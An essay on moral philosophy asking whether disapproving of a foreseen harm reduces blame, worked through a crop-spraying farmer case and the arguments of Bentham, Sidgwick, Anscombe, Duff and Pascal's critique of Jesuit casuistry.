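# Moral responsibility for foreseeable harm that one disapproves of

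## The question, the terms and a worked case

Moral responsibility for foreseeable harm is a subject in moral philosophy, with closely related questions in criminal law and moral psychology. It concerns people who act knowing that somebody else will probably suffer as a result. They often say afterwards, and often truthfully, that they never wanted anyone to suffer. Philosophers disagree about whether not wanting the harm clears a person of blame, reduces the blame or leaves it unchanged.

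A farmer plans to spray a field on a windy day. If he sprays today, the drift gives his neighbour a 60% chance of falling ill. If he waits a week, the chance falls to 5%, but the delay costs him £2,000. He knows all this and sprays today, saying sincerely that he hates the thought of his neighbour being ill.

The case is an ordinary one. Spray can travel hundreds of feet as droplets and several miles as vapour, according to CASL (2021), the agricultural law centre at Penn State, and some of the people it reaches get rashes or asthma. We assume that the farmer is a sane adult, that nobody is threatening him, and that the neighbour has not agreed to run the risk. On these figures, if a hundred farmers in his position waited, they would spend £200,000 between them and prevent about 55 neighbours from falling ill, at roughly £3,600 per illness. How reasonable it is to expect farmers to pay that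 depends on how bad the illness is.

### Harm, wrong, blame and compensation

If the drift does make the neighbour ill, the farmer has caused harm, which is the weakest charge against him. *Blame* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a hurricane that wrecks a city's harbour. People say the hurricane is to blame, but nobody resents it. Causing harm also doesn't show that a person acted wrongly. If the farmer had waited the week, when the chance of illness was 5%, and the drift had still made the neighbour ill, he would have caused the same illness, but few people would say he should have acted differently.

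Whether he acted wrongly depends on whether the reasons against spraying that day outweighed the reasons for it. One can judge that before anyone falls ill. If the spraying was wrong, it was wrong even in the four cases in ten where the neighbour stays well.

Culpability means being open to justified blame for something. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame*, responsibility implies only that others can reasonably expect a person to answer for an act, while culpability adds that the person was at fault. Someone can act wrongly without being culpable. If a violent landlord had stood over the farmer and ordered him to spray, spraying might still have been wrong, but blaming the farmer for it might be unfair.

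Owing compensation is a separate matter from being to blame. On 2 July 1953 a flying service sprayed the herbicide 2,4-D over Roy Gary's rice in Louisiana, and the pilot stopped when he judged the wind too high. The wind carried some of the spray more than three miles north to Julian Gotreaux's farm, where it ruined his peas and all but one bale of his cotton. The trial court found no negligence and dismissed Gotreaux's claim. In *Gotreaux v. Gary*, Justice Moise (1957), writing for the Supreme Court of Louisiana, awarded him $2,405.75, holding that liability in such cases does not require negligence or fault. In Arizona, by contrast, a claimant probably has to prove negligence, according to the *50 State Survey* (2020), a state-by-state digest that covers crop spraying. Where the Louisiana rule holds, a grower can owe money for damage that nobody could blame him for. Conversely, a farmer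 who sent his neighbour a generous cheque before spraying would still have to justify the damage.

### What the farmer intended, foresaw and wanted

An intended effect is one that the agent aims at, as an end or as a means to an end. A foreseen effect is one that the agent expects, as certain or as probable. A foreseeable effect is one that a reasonable person in the agent's place would expect, whether or not the agent does. The farmer foresees the illness, since he knows the odds. If a more careless farmer never looked at the weather, he would not foresee the illness, but it would still be foreseeable. In American negligence law, as CASL explains, the claimant has to show that the injury was a "reasonably foreseeable" result of what the sprayer did wrong.

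In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, distinguishes intended effects from merely foreseen ones by asking whether the agent would consider the action a failure if the expected effect did not happen. If the neighbour stays well, the farmer does not consider his spraying a failure. The weeds are dead, he still has the £2,000, and he is relieved. The illness is therefore a side effect, neither his end nor a means to it. Suppose instead that the farmer covets the neighbour's land and sprays to make him ill enough to sell. His plan would then fail if the neighbour stayed well, so he intends the illness as a means.

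The test has to use the agent's beliefs at the time of acting. Duff imagines a swindler who sends a fraudulent begging letter to a woman who sees through it and sends money anyway. He gets the money without deceiving her, but he still intended to deceive her, because when he wrote the letter he thought he would get nothing otherwise.

Intention in this sense does not depend on how likely the outcome is. A person can fire at a distant target, expecting to miss, and still intend to hit it. The farmer who covets the land would intend the illness even if it were only 5% likely, whereas the farmer who hates the thought of it does not intend it even at 60%. Some moral philosophers use the word more broadly, to include whatever the agent foresaw as certain or probable. Insurers ignore the difference for their own reasons. The farm liability policies that CASL describes exclude damage that the policyholder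 expects or intends.

Wanting and intending can each occur without the other. A patient intends to have a painful operation but wants it only as a way to get well. In another of Duff's examples, a teacher gives an essay the failing mark it deserves, knowing that this will hurt the student. He is rather pleased about that, because she has annoyed him all term. He wants her to be hurt but does not intend it, because he is marking the essay on its merits. If she took the news cheerfully, he would not think his marking had failed.

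"I did not want it" can mean "I was not aiming at it" or "I disliked it". A hired killer who cares only about his fee might honestly say that he disliked the death, but he aimed at it. The farmer can truthfully say both things about the illness, so it is easy to attribute to his dislike a moral difference that is due to his not aiming at it.

A motive is the desire that moves the agent to act. The farmer's motive is the wish to keep £2,000. His dislike of the illness gave him a reason to wait, but he did not act on it. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill distinguishes motive from intention. The intention is what the agent wills to do, and the morality of the act depends entirely on it. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it. If the motive makes no difference to the act, it makes none to the act's morality, though it may greatly change what others think of him. J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman,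 had objected that when a tyrant saves a drowning enemy in order to torture him, the motive makes the rescue wrong. Mill answered that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in more than his motive, because the rescue is only the first step of a far worse act. If two farmers spray the same field on the same day, one from greed and the other from fear of his creditors, they differ only in motive. By Mill's rule their acts are morally the same, though a neighbour may think better of the frightened farmer.

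### Three replies to an accusation

When the neighbour accuses the farmer, and the farmer admits that the spray was his, he has three kinds of reply left.

The farmer can deny responsibility. The legal philosopher Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, takes responsibility in its basic sense to be the ability to explain oneself by offering justifications and excuses. If the farmer sprayed because of a psychotic delusion, he would lack that ability for that act. He can instead offer a justification, which is a reason that makes the act permissible despite the harm. For example, locusts may have been a day away and the whole valley may have lived off that field. Or he can offer an excuse, which is a fact that removes or reduces blame for a wrong act. Gardner's example is a man who strays onto a film set, thinks the fight around him is real and injures someone in what he takes to be self-defence.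 He may have hit harder than even a real attack would have warranted, but his fear was reasonable and excuses the excessive force without justifying it.

In *A Plea for Excuses*, Austin (1956) says that people who justify an act accept responsibility for it but deny that it was bad, while people who excuse it admit that it was bad but do not accept full responsibility, or any. Later writers dispute his account of excuses. Duff argues in *Excuses, Moral and Legal* that to offer an excuse is to answer for the act, which only a responsible person can do. Someone with an excuse must still answer for the act but does not deserve blame for it. Austin himself had noticed the difficulty, writing that someone who pleads that he acted only "unwillingly or reluctantly" is often not evading responsibility at all.

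When the farmer says he disliked the harm to his neighbour, it is not obvious whether he means to deny responsibility or to justify the spraying. As a denial, the plea is weak, since describing how he felt about the risk shows that he understood it. As a justification, it seems odd, because hating the neighbour's illness is, if anything, a reason to wait. The £2,000 might justify the spraying, but a farmer with no feeling for his neighbour could cite it just as well. "I was not aiming at it" is a more promising defence, because under the principle of double effect a harm may sometimes be permissible as a side effect when it would not be permissible as a means. The farmer's dislike of the harm has no obvious place in that argument.

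So the plea is most naturally an excuse. Sliwa, in *The Power of Excuses*, argues that an excuse shows that the wrong did not come from the lack of a morally adequate intention at the moment of acting. "I didn't mean to" works when something such as a slip, or a fact the person could not have known, kept them from carrying out a decent plan. Jones stirs poison into Smith's tea. If he had every reason to think it was sugar, he has an excuse. If he thought there was some chance it was poison and did not check, he risked Smith's life and has no excuse. The farmer looks more like Jones in the second case. He may well be sincere, because people keep desires that they do not act on. Someone out for a run can strongly want to be at her desk, though she cannot at that moment intend to stay there. But for Sliwa an excuse depends on intention, and the farmer intended to spray.

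A rival account, going back to Hume, ties excuses to character. On one version, a wrongdoer has an excuse if the act did not come from a reprehensible motive. The farmer has a stronger claim to an excuse on this version, since wanting to save £2,000 is not wicked. Sliwa objects that a student who cheats in an exam to spare her parents disappointment has no reprehensible motive but is still not excused. Duff discusses another kind of excuse, found in Marcia Baron's work, that is meant to stop other people from inferring bad sentiments from bad conduct, and "I did not want it" sounds much like an excuse of this kind.

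It may also be a partial excuse. Austin observed that few excuses get anyone off completely, and that the average one takes us "only out of the fire into the frying pan". A farmer who says that he hated doing it may be asking only to be blamed less.

### The two claims

The strong claim is that disapproval makes no difference to blame. Disapproval is the agent's attitude against an effect of his own act, and it can range from an idle wish to a settled readiness to give something up to avoid the effect. Suppose three farmers spray the same field in the same wind, with the same figures and knowledge. Ahmed hates the thought of the neighbour being ill. Brown does not care. Clark rather likes the idea, though he would spray just the same if the neighbour were away. None of them intends the illness. If the strong claim is true, all three are equally culpable for it, so one convincing difference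 in culpability between any two of them would refute the claim.

The weaker claim is that disapproval may change the degree of blame but never removes it. Someone who holds it can say that Ahmed deserves less blame than Brown, as long as Ahmed deserves some. A counterexample would be a case in which disapproval alone, without ignorance, threats or a good enough reason for spraying, removed all blame.

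Both claims assume that the spraying was wrong. If £2,000 was reason enough to run the risk, Ahmed and Brown are not to blame for anything, and Clark is to blame at most for his pleasure, since people blame one another for attitudes as well as acts. Defenders of the strong claim can also use this distinction to answer anyone who recoils from Clark. They can agree that he is the nastiest of the three but deny that he is any more to blame for the illness. How well this reply works depends partly on what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pamela Hieronymi's view that blaming someone involves judging that they have shown ill will. On a view like hers, it is harder to separate what Clark feels about his neighbour from what he is to blame for.

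## Sidgwick's argument that not wanting the harm is no defence

The classic argument that the farmer's plea fails comes from Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. The argument takes up about half a page. Sidgwick was clarifying a distinction that earlier utilitarians had drawn, and he seems to have expected no objection.

### From Bentham to Sidgwick

Sir Walter Tyrrel shot William II of England with an arrow during a stag hunt, and the king died of the wound. Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, invented several versions of the story to clarify what people mean by an intentional killing. In one, Tyrrel hates the king and shoots for the pleasure of destroying him. In another, he wants to rob the body. Bentham calls the death directly intentional in both, because the prospect of it was a link in the chain of causes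 that led Tyrrel to shoot.

In another version, Tyrrel is hunting a stag. He sees the king riding the same way, does not want to kill him, and thinks he is as likely to hit the king as the stag. He shoots anyway and kills the king. Bentham calls this death obliquely intentional because Tyrrel foresaw that it was likely but was not motivated by it. The farmer is in much the same position regarding his neighbour's illness.

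In the next chapter, *Of Consciousness*, Bentham argues that someone who knows all the relevant circumstances, and does not mistakenly expect something to prevent the outcome, must intend it directly or obliquely. He writes that a fully informed Tyrrel perhaps did not positively wish the king dead, but "in a certain sense he intended it".

John Austin, a legal philosopher who lectured on the subject in 1828 (not the later Austin who wrote *A Plea for Excuses*), dropped the words "in a certain sense". He held that the only things people will are their own bodily movements, and that they intend whatever they expect to follow. Suppose a gunman shoots at an enemy who is talking to a bystander. He thinks it quite likely that he will hit the bystander, and he does. In Austin's view, he intended the bystander's death, though it served no purpose of his. Austin did not even require the harm to be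 likely. If a man is shooting at a mark on his garden fence, and it occurs to him that the fence may not stop the ball, he intends to hurt the passer-by on the other side. By that standard, the farmer who waits a week and leaves his neighbour with a 5% risk also intends the illness, which is hard to believe.

Sidgwick is more moderate. He counts as intended every consequence that the agent foresees as certain or probable, which includes the farmer's 60% and presumably excludes the 5%. He argues that we cannot "evade responsibility" for bad consequences we foresaw by pleading that we did not want them, either for their own sake or as a means to something else. He says these "undesired accompaniments" of the results we want are "clearly chosen or willed by us".

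### The argument step by step

Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. When we judge an act right or wrong, we are judging what the agent chose.
2. An agent who foresees that a harm will accompany the result he wants, and goes ahead, chooses the harm along with the result.
3. A person can be to blame for a harm that he chose without having desired it.
4. So a person cannot escape blame for a foreseen harm by showing that he did not desire it.

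The idea that we judge what the agent chose fits a good deal of ordinary practice. Sidgwick points out that we still blame a man when some outside cause frustrates his wrong intention, so we can't be judging the actual outcome. If the neighbour happens to stay well, the farmer still made the same choice. Nor are we strictly judging the agent's feelings, which are only partly under his control. Sidgwick borrows Bentham's case of a man who prosecutes somebody out of malice, believing him guilty. If prosecuting is his duty, and nobody else can do it as well, it would be absurd to tell him to drop the case because he cannot get rid of his malice. He can refrain from insulting the accused or taking unfair advantage of him, since those are separate acts. But when his duty requires exactly what he would do out of malice, he cannot choose which of the two motives he acts from.

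If the prosecutor's malice does not make the prosecution wrong, then by the same reasoning the farmer's dislike of the illness does not make the spraying right.

However, the case of the prosecutor is about whether the act is right, which is a separate question from whether the agent is culpable. Sidgwick himself grants that people commonly think acts with the same foreseen results "better" or "worse" because of the desires or aversions behind them. Someone who regards blame as a response to ill will could accept everything he says about right and wrong and still blame Clark, who rather likes the idea of the neighbour being ill, more than Ahmed, who hates it. So even if the step is sound, it does not establish the strong claim that disapproval makes no difference to blame.

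The next step depends on what "chooses" means. A tenant who takes a cheap flat above a bar chooses the noise only in the sense that she takes the cheap flat with it over a dearer one without it. Even so, she can hardly complain afterwards that somebody imposed the noise on her. The farmer likewise took the £2,000 with the higher risk to his neighbour over the safer delay. In this thin sense he chose the risk, or at least 55 percentage points of it, since waiting would not have removed the other five. The argument works without the phrase "clearly willed", which is too strong for this kind of choice.

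The claim that blame does not require desire looks like the safest step, though some of the obvious examples do not quite prove it. The Tyrrel who kills the king to rob him is a murderer even though he has no feelings about the death for its own sake, but he does want it as a means. The stag-hunting Tyrrel is a better test, because he doesn't want the death in any way. Most people would presumably still blame him, since a stag is not worth a likely human death. If he had been shooting at a wolf that was about to kill a child, his feelings about the king would have been the same, but he might deserve much less blame, or none, because he would have had a better reason to shoot.

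This also limits the conclusion. A person cannot clear himself by saying he did not want the harm, but he may be able to do so by pointing to something else, such as the child.

### Intention and responsibility

Sidgwick conflates the claim that people intend the effects they foresee with the claim that they are responsible for those effects.

Sidgwick supports his claim about intention with an example in a footnote. A nihilist, a revolutionary of the kind then trying to kill the tsars, blows up a train carrying an emperor and other people. Sidgwick thinks it would be correct to say simply that the nihilist intended to kill the emperor, but absurd to say that he "did not intend" to kill the others, even if he had no desire to kill them and considered their deaths a lamentable incident in his plans.

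Saying that the nihilist didn't intend to kill the passengers does sound absurd, but perhaps for reasons that don't support Sidgwick's argument. "He didn't intend to kill them" normally suggests an accident, as if he had thought the other carriages were empty, which is false. The passengers' deaths are also about as certain as the emperor's, and such a denial sounds less absurd when the harm is less likely. Few people would say, without a good deal of explanation, that the farmer intended to make his neighbour ill. And by Duff's test of failure, the nihilist does not intend to kill the passengers, because his plan would have fully succeeded if the emperor had died and everyone else had survived.

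The difference also affects what people do next. Suppose the wind changes just before the farmer starts, so that the drift will miss his neighbour. A farmer who wanted to make the neighbour so ill that he would sell his land would wait for the wind to change back. A farmer who only wanted to kill weeds would start spraying. If we say that both intended the illness, we need another word for what only one of them was trying to do. Bentham's terms "direct" and "oblique" at least marked that distinction. Sidgwick might reply that he was only laying down a convenient usage. He recommends it "for purposes of exact moral or jural discussion" and concedes that in ordinary speech an act's intention usually means its desired consequences. But we most need to keep the two apart in an exact discussion.

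None of this weakens the claim about responsibility. It would matter to someone who believed that, carelessness aside, people are responsible only for what they intend. That person must either widen the meaning of "intend" to cover the passengers' deaths or excuse the nihilist for them. Anyone without that belief can say that the nihilist is responsible for the deaths because he knew the passengers would die and could have left the train alone.

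Sidgwick writes that it is best to define intention broadly because we cannot evade responsibility for the harm we foresaw. His claim about responsibility is his reason for adopting the definition, so it does not depend on the definition. *Foresight, intention and responsibility* (1989) also separates the question of what people intend from the question of what they are responsible for. It rejects, for moral purposes, the legal presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they intentionally do. It then considers a proposal on which foresight is sufficient but not necessary for responsibility.

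### Anscombe's attack

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, traced most of what she disliked in twentieth-century English ethics to this half-page of Sidgwick. She called his definition of intention "obviously incorrect" and doubted that anyone would still defend it. But she saw that refuting the definition would not be enough, so she restated his thesis without it. In her version, if a man can foresee an effect of his action, not intending it makes no difference to his responsibility for it. She thought that many people would accept this, and that it sounded "rather edifying", which she took to be a bad sign. Many did accept it later. Oakley (1994), in *Consequentialism, moral responsibility, and the intention/foresight distinction*, observed that many recent discussions rejected the moral significance of the distinction between intended and foreseen consequences.

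Anscombe's counterexample is a man who is responsible for supporting a child. It would be bad of him to stop paying because he was tired of it, or to force somebody else to do something, even something admirable. Now he has to choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, which would end his support for the child. Anscombe doesn't specify the disgraceful act, but it could be giving false evidence against an innocent colleague.

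She argues that if the man is just as responsible for the child's loss when it is a side effect of going to prison as when he causes it on purpose, he has to weigh the badness of withdrawing support against the badness of giving false evidence. He may well decide that deliberately abandoning a child is worse than lying, and so he lies. Once he thinks this way, he can reasonably consider only consequences. If he judges that no great harm will result, he can do something far more disgraceful than abandoning the child. If he is wrong, he can say that he did not foresee the harm and so is not responsible for it.

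Anscombe proposes instead that a man is responsible for the bad consequences of his bad actions, gets no credit for their good consequences, and is not responsible for the bad consequences of his good actions. By this rule, the man who goes to prison is not responsible for the child's hardship. The perjurer is responsible for any harm his lie leads to, whether or not he foresaw it.

Anscombe was defending the view, which she found in Jewish and Christian ethics, that some acts are wrong whatever follows from refusing to do them. Cavanaugh (2015), in *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*, explains why she thought this view needed the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. Suppose an innocent person will die unless a man commits a murder. If he is as answerable for the death that follows his refusal as for one he brings about on purpose,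 then refusing to murder makes him a murderer. "Never commit murder" would forbid both of his options. Anscombe concluded in a 1961 paper that without the distinction these prohibitions break down and we can only weigh evils against each other.

Anscombe used the word "consequentialism" for the outlook she was attacking. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that she meant a view on which it is irrelevant whether a person intends something. Philosophers now generally use the word for a different view, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Someone can think that people must answer for foreseen harm without accepting that theory.

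### How good is the attack?

The case of the child is a strong objection to the view that a side effect always counts exactly as much as the same effect would if the agent had aimed at it. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the man has to answer for the side effect. If someone asks him why his child has nothing to live on, he has a good answer, because he could have kept paying only by telling lies that got an innocent colleague into trouble. When he gives that answer, he accepts responsibility for the hardship and justifies it.

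Under Anscombe's rule, he wouldn't have to answer for the bad consequences of going to prison rather than lying, because going to prison is the good action. That seems too easy on him. If his sister would take the child in and he never asks her, most people would blame him. Anscombe could say that he still has a duty to maintain the child as best he can, and that he is neglecting it. This is probably right, but then he must answer for the child's hardship too.

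The argument about murder has a similar weakness. A person can define murder as intentionally killing an innocent person, forbid it without exception, and still think that the man who refuses has to answer for the death he foresaw. His answer is that he could have prevented it only by committing murder. Someone who holds this view needs the distinction between intending and foreseeing to say what the rule forbids, but not to decide who has to answer for what.

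Anscombe also changed Sidgwick's claim when she paraphrased it. He wrote that we cannot *evade* responsibility for harm by pleading that we did not desire it. In her paraphrase, not desiring the harm makes no *difference* to our responsibility. Sidgwick's wording commits him only to the weaker claim that disapproval never removes blame, which leaves open whether it can reduce blame. Anscombe was attacking something closer to the stronger claim.

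In a note to an earlier chapter, Sidgwick had also allowed for Anscombe's example of the man who goes to prison rather than give false evidence. He leaves open there whether we are responsible for all the foreseen consequences of our acts or, where a definite moral rule prescribes the act, only for those "within a certain range". The man in the example is following such a rule. In fairness to Anscombe, Sidgwick writes of "any foreseen bad consequences" in the passage she attacks and mentions no exemption.

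Her worry that a man could escape responsibility by failing to foresee the results of his act is serious only if nothing but expected results can make an act bad. A witness who lies on oath knows that he is lying even if he fails to foresee the results, and we can blame him for the lie. Sidgwick also did not excuse every failure of foresight. He allowed some blame for carelessness when it came from an earlier wilful neglect of duty.

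The rule that Anscombe put in place of Sidgwick's thesis also has difficulties. A man tells a small lie to get out of a dinner. His host, with her evening free, goes for a walk, and a falling branch kills her. The lie was a bad action and her death was a bad consequence of it, so the rule makes him responsible for her death, which very few people would accept.

The farmer is a harder case for Anscombe. Unlike perjury, spraying a field is not in itself a bad kind of action. If it counts as a good action, he is not responsible for the illness. It could count as a bad one only because of the danger to his neighbour, and then we have to hold the side effect against him before we can apply her rule. Anscombe allows expected consequences to affect whether some acts are unjust. She says it is normally unjust to take a man's machine and destroy it, but perhaps not if blowing it up would divert a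 flood. If a foreseen benefit can make an act just, it is difficult to see why a foreseen harm could not make one unjust. The farmer would then have to answer for the danger because he foresaw it, much as Sidgwick held.

Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, objects mainly to Anscombe's history. He sees no reason to blame Sidgwick rather than Bentham for failing to separate foreseen from intended consequences, and he calls the dramatic break she found between Mill and Sidgwick "a piece of fiction". On his account, Bentham was already willing to weigh the consequences of any act, and Mill retreated from this under attack from the Cambridge philosopher William Whewell.

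The historical correction seems right, though it doesn't address whether the thesis is true. Cremaschi is less convincing when he suggests that the position in the seventh edition is not an appropriate target for Anscombe, and that she may therefore have been using an early one. The seventh edition contains the definition in plain words. Anscombe overstated it slightly by applying it to any foreseen consequence, when Sidgwick had specified consequences foreseen as certain or probable.

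In *The Elements of Politics*, Sidgwick proposed rules of war that forbid any harm that does not materially help towards victory, or that helps only slightly compared with its size. Cremaschi also argues that these rules protect civilians at least as well as the older just-war doctrine that Anscombe defended. Anscombe would presumably answer that such rules stop protecting civilians once the military gain is large enough, and that this was her objection all along.

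### What is left of each position

Sidgwick's definition of intention fails, but Anscombe offers a better way to make his point. In *Intention*, as Cavanaugh quotes it, she calls an effect voluntary but not intentional if the agent knew beforehand that it would accompany the action and could have prevented it by giving the action up. The farmer's extra 55 points of risk fit this description closely. If we replace "chosen or willed" with "voluntary", Sidgwick can still conclude that not wanting the harm is no defence, without claiming that the farmer intended anyone's illness.

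Over her career, Anscombe did not think that people could ignore the harm they did not intend. Cavanaugh quotes a 1939 pamphlet in which Anscombe, then a student of about twenty, wrote that no action can be excused if its consequences involve a greater evil than the good of the action itself, even if those consequences are "accidental", meaning outside the agent's purpose. Cremaschi reports that in the 1980s Anscombe proposed a modest "principle of side effects", under which causing a person's death "does not necessarily incur guilt" where one may not aim at it. The word "necessarily" allows for cases in which it does, and she accepted that a clearly foreseeable death should sometimes rule out an action even though nobody is aiming at it. On Cremaschi's reading, even Aquinas, whose discussion of self-defence is the origin of double effect, held that the events that usually follow from an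 act affect its goodness, whether the agent sought or only foresaw them.

Anscombe's distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm still stands, and so does her example of the man who can no longer support his child because he is in prison. Sidgwick gives no reason to think that this man is as bad as one who abandons his child on purpose, and if Sidgwick's thesis implied that they were equally bad, that would be a reason to doubt the thesis. One can hold that people are responsible for the side effects of their actions without settling how much those effects count against them.

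The two philosophers are closer on the farmer's plea than the tone of her article suggests. She distinguishes what a person aims at from what he only foresees, and whether he likes an effect does not determine which it is. She also scorned the idea that people could change what they intended by making a little speech to themselves. Ahmed can truthfully say that he was not aiming at his neighbour's illness, but Clark can truthfully say the same.

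## What a private disapproval consists of and what it can show

Ahmed and Clark both sprayed, though Ahmed hates the thought of his neighbour being ill and Clark rather likes it. If Ahmed says he disapproved of the harm, he could be reporting any of several attitudes, and we can learn much more about him from some than from others.

### What the farmer might mean

He may mean only that he hoped the illness would not happen. While he filled the tank, he hoped the wind would drop. He can hope this and spray anyway, because the hope doesn't require him to do anything.

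The farmer may mean that he would have preferred to kill the weeds without endangering anybody. Almost everyone who causes harm as a side effect could say this, since the harm does nothing for them. Even Brown, who does not care about his neighbour, might prefer spray that didn't drift, because a neighbour who fell ill might sue. But the farmer could only spray or wait, and his preference for an option he didn't have doesn't show how he ranked those two. He could have that preference and still choose the risk, in Sidgwick's sense of choosing whatever accompanies the result one wants.

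Duff discusses a man who is desperate to leave London and boards the first plane out, knowing that it is going to Manchester, which he dislikes. He does not intend to go to Manchester, because he would have escaped just as well if the plane had landed at Luton. But he goes there intentionally, since he boards the plane "despite the fact that it goes to Manchester". His dislike of Manchester gave him a reason not to board, but his desire to get away was stronger. The farmer likewise sprays despite the risk to his neighbour.

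In Duff's view, people have to answer for an expected side effect when there was a reason against causing it. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows he will mark the snow, but it makes no sense to ask him to justify this unless there was a reason to leave the snow alone. The neighbour's health is a reason not to spray, whatever the farmer feels about it, so Brown has to answer for the risk as much as Ahmed does.

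The farmer may mean something stronger, that he preferred waiting and losing £2,000 to spraying at a 60% risk. If so, it is hard to see why he sprayed, though one possible explanation is weakness of will. He might decide on Monday to wait, then get the sprayer out on Tuesday after a letter comes from the bank, thinking all the while that he should put it back. Anybody can say this afterwards, but it is easier to believe if he told his neighbour on Monday to expect spraying next week.

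The other explanation is coercion. If a violent landlord will beat the farmer for waiting, the farmer would rather wait unharmed than spray, but he can't. Even under coercion, he prefers spraying to his only alternative, which is to wait and be beaten. If he has an excuse, it is that the alternative was so bad.

The farmer's regret comes too late to show what he preferred when he sprayed. It also depends on luck, since he will probably feel only relief if the neighbour stays well. If the neighbour falls ill and the farmer is miserable, but he sprays in the same wind next year, then he regretted the illness but not the decision. If he waits next year and loses the £2,000, he may well have come to regret the decision, which is to his credit now but doesn't change what he did before.

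Open protest differs from all of these because other people can respond to it. Suppose the farmer belongs to a co-operative, and its manager tells the members to spray today. Ahmed argues against this at the meeting, in front of people he has to work with, then goes home and sprays. His protest might have changed the manager's mind or given the neighbour some warning, and it probably lost him some goodwill. A member who silently hated the plan did nothing for the neighbour. Still, if Ahmed was free to refuse, he chose the risk too.

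### What he would have given up

The farmer could have had many of these attitudes and still chosen the harm, so it is better to ask what he would have given up to avoid it and whether he looked for a safer way to get what he wanted.

Waiting would have cost him £2,000 and reduced his neighbour's risk by 55 percentage points. He chose not to wait, so avoiding that much risk was worth less than £2,000 to him. If he would have waited at a cost of £1,500, his disapproval was worth between £1,500 and £2,000, and it would be unfair to call it an idle wish. If he would have sprayed even to save £20, his disapproval was worth less than £20, however upset he felt.

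Suppose he could have left a strip unsprayed along his neighbour's boundary, losing £100 worth of crop but cutting the risk from 60% to 30%. That comes to about £330 for each illness prevented, less than a tenth of what it costs to prevent one by waiting. A farmer who can't face losing £2,000 but leaves the strip has shown some concern for his neighbour. It is harder to believe that a farmer who does neither is concerned. He could also have telephoned so that the neighbour could spend the day somewhere else. If he didn't telephone for fear that the neighbour would object, that counts against him more than his unwillingness to lose £2,000.

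Failing to take an easy precaution is usually better evidence of indifference than failing to take an expensive one. Many people who care about their neighbours would hesitate to lose £2,000, but few of them would mind making a telephone call.

The most obvious limit of the test is poverty. £2,000 may be a week's profit for one farmer and enough to decide whether another keeps his house. We can partly correct for this by asking what the farmer would have done if his own daughter had been downwind. If the poor farmer would have sprayed even then, because he saw no other way to keep her housed, his refusal to wait is weak evidence of how much he cares about the neighbour. If the rich farmer would have waited for his daughter but not for his neighbour, then money didn't prevent him from waiting. Most people think it permissible to care more about one's own daughter, so we should expect some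 difference, but it could be far too large.

Ignorance also limits what a failure to act can show. A farmer who doesn't know that leaving a strip would help hasn't refused to pay £100 for his neighbour's safety. His failure to find out may be some evidence of how much he minds the harm, since people who dread a result tend to look for ways to avoid it, but it is weak evidence if he had no reason to think there was anything to find.

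Panic also makes the test unreliable. If the farmer had ten minutes to decide before the rain came, what he gave up under pressure may be quite different from what he would have given up after some thought. A farmer who took time to consider the matter does not have this excuse.

Finally, he might have been willing to pay for the wrong reason. A farmer who would have given up £1,500 to avoid being sued has not shown that he cares about anybody's health. It would help to know what he would have paid if nobody could have traced the illness to him, though it is hard to see how anyone else could find out. Even with a perfect measurement, we would learn only how strong his disapproval was. If £2,000 was not a good enough reason for spraying, a farmer who would have given up £1,900 still acted wrongly.

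### Pascal's Jesuit

A much older discussion concerns people who try to make their conduct right by thinking the right thoughts. *The Provincial Letters of Blaise Pascal*, a series published in 1656 and 1657, defended the theologian Antoine Arnauld, whose colleagues at the Sorbonne were threatening to censure him. Arnauld was a Jansenist, a member of a strict Catholic movement in conflict with the Jesuits. Pascal attacked the Jesuits' casuists, the theologians who worked out how moral rules apply to particular cases.

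In the seventh letter, part of which Law and Religion Forum reproduces, a friendly Jesuit explains the "grand method of directing the intention". A person about to do something forbidden should make some permissible end his purpose in doing it. He says the Jesuits do try to talk people out of forbidden acts, but "when we cannot prevent the action, we at least purify the motive".

One of his cases is a man who has been hit in the face. The casuist Lessius says the man must not intend to avenge himself, but he may intend to avoid disgrace, and for that purpose he may repel the insult immediately, even with a sword. The purified motive doesn't have to be noble. Another authority lets a son desire his father's death, and rejoice when it comes, as long as he is thinking of what he will gain and has nothing against his father personally. Servants can help with their masters' wicked errands if they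 think about the profit instead of the evil. The Jesuit refuses to help only those who do evil for its own sake.

By this standard the farmer is not to blame, because he was thinking about his £2,000. Even a farmer who wanted to make his neighbour ill enough to sell would not be to blame, as long as he was thinking about the land.

The method fails the test of what a person would give up for his disapproval. The man with the sword has renounced revenge, but he strikes when he would have struck anyway, and just as hard, so his opponent sees no difference.

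Pascal is not entirely fair to the casuists. He invented the Jesuit, though the Jesuit quotes real authors, and he had to defend the accuracy of his quotations in a later letter. Several of the passages also set conditions on the man's situation. Lessius requires the man to respond at once, which rules out going home and coming back with friends. Another casuist, Layman, allows a soldier to accept a duel only if he would otherwise lose his honour or his fortune. These rules may be much too lax, but a man cannot satisfy them by redirecting his thoughts.

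The casuist Hurtado de Mendoza considers a gentleman who is challenged to a duel and fears that people will call him a coward if he refuses. He says that the gentleman may go to the appointed field, intending only to take a stroll there and to defend himself if anyone attacks him. Pascal's narrator replies ironically that this does not properly permit duels, since the casuist is so convinced they are forbidden that he avoids calling this one a duel. The narrator's point is that it is a duel all the same. But the casuist's argument is better than it sounds, because the gentleman may well not intend to fight. If the challenger failed to turn up, the gentleman would have saved his honour without a fight and would presumably go home happy. The casuist's mistake is to conclude that the gentleman is therefore "guilty of no sin whatever", when he has knowingly walked into a fight that he could have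 avoided by staying at home.

Some evidence also supports Pascal. In 1679 the Roman Inquisition condemned a list of lax moral opinions. One of them, listed in Catholic Fidelity's *source of catholic dogma 1200-1300*, was that a servant commits no mortal sin if, for fear of something like dismissal, he knowingly lets his master climb on his shoulders to get through a window and rape a girl. This servant pleads fear and does not redirect his intention, but his case is close to that of the servants in Pascal's letter. The condemnation suggests that Pascal did not invent the problem, though it does not show how many Jesuits held such views.

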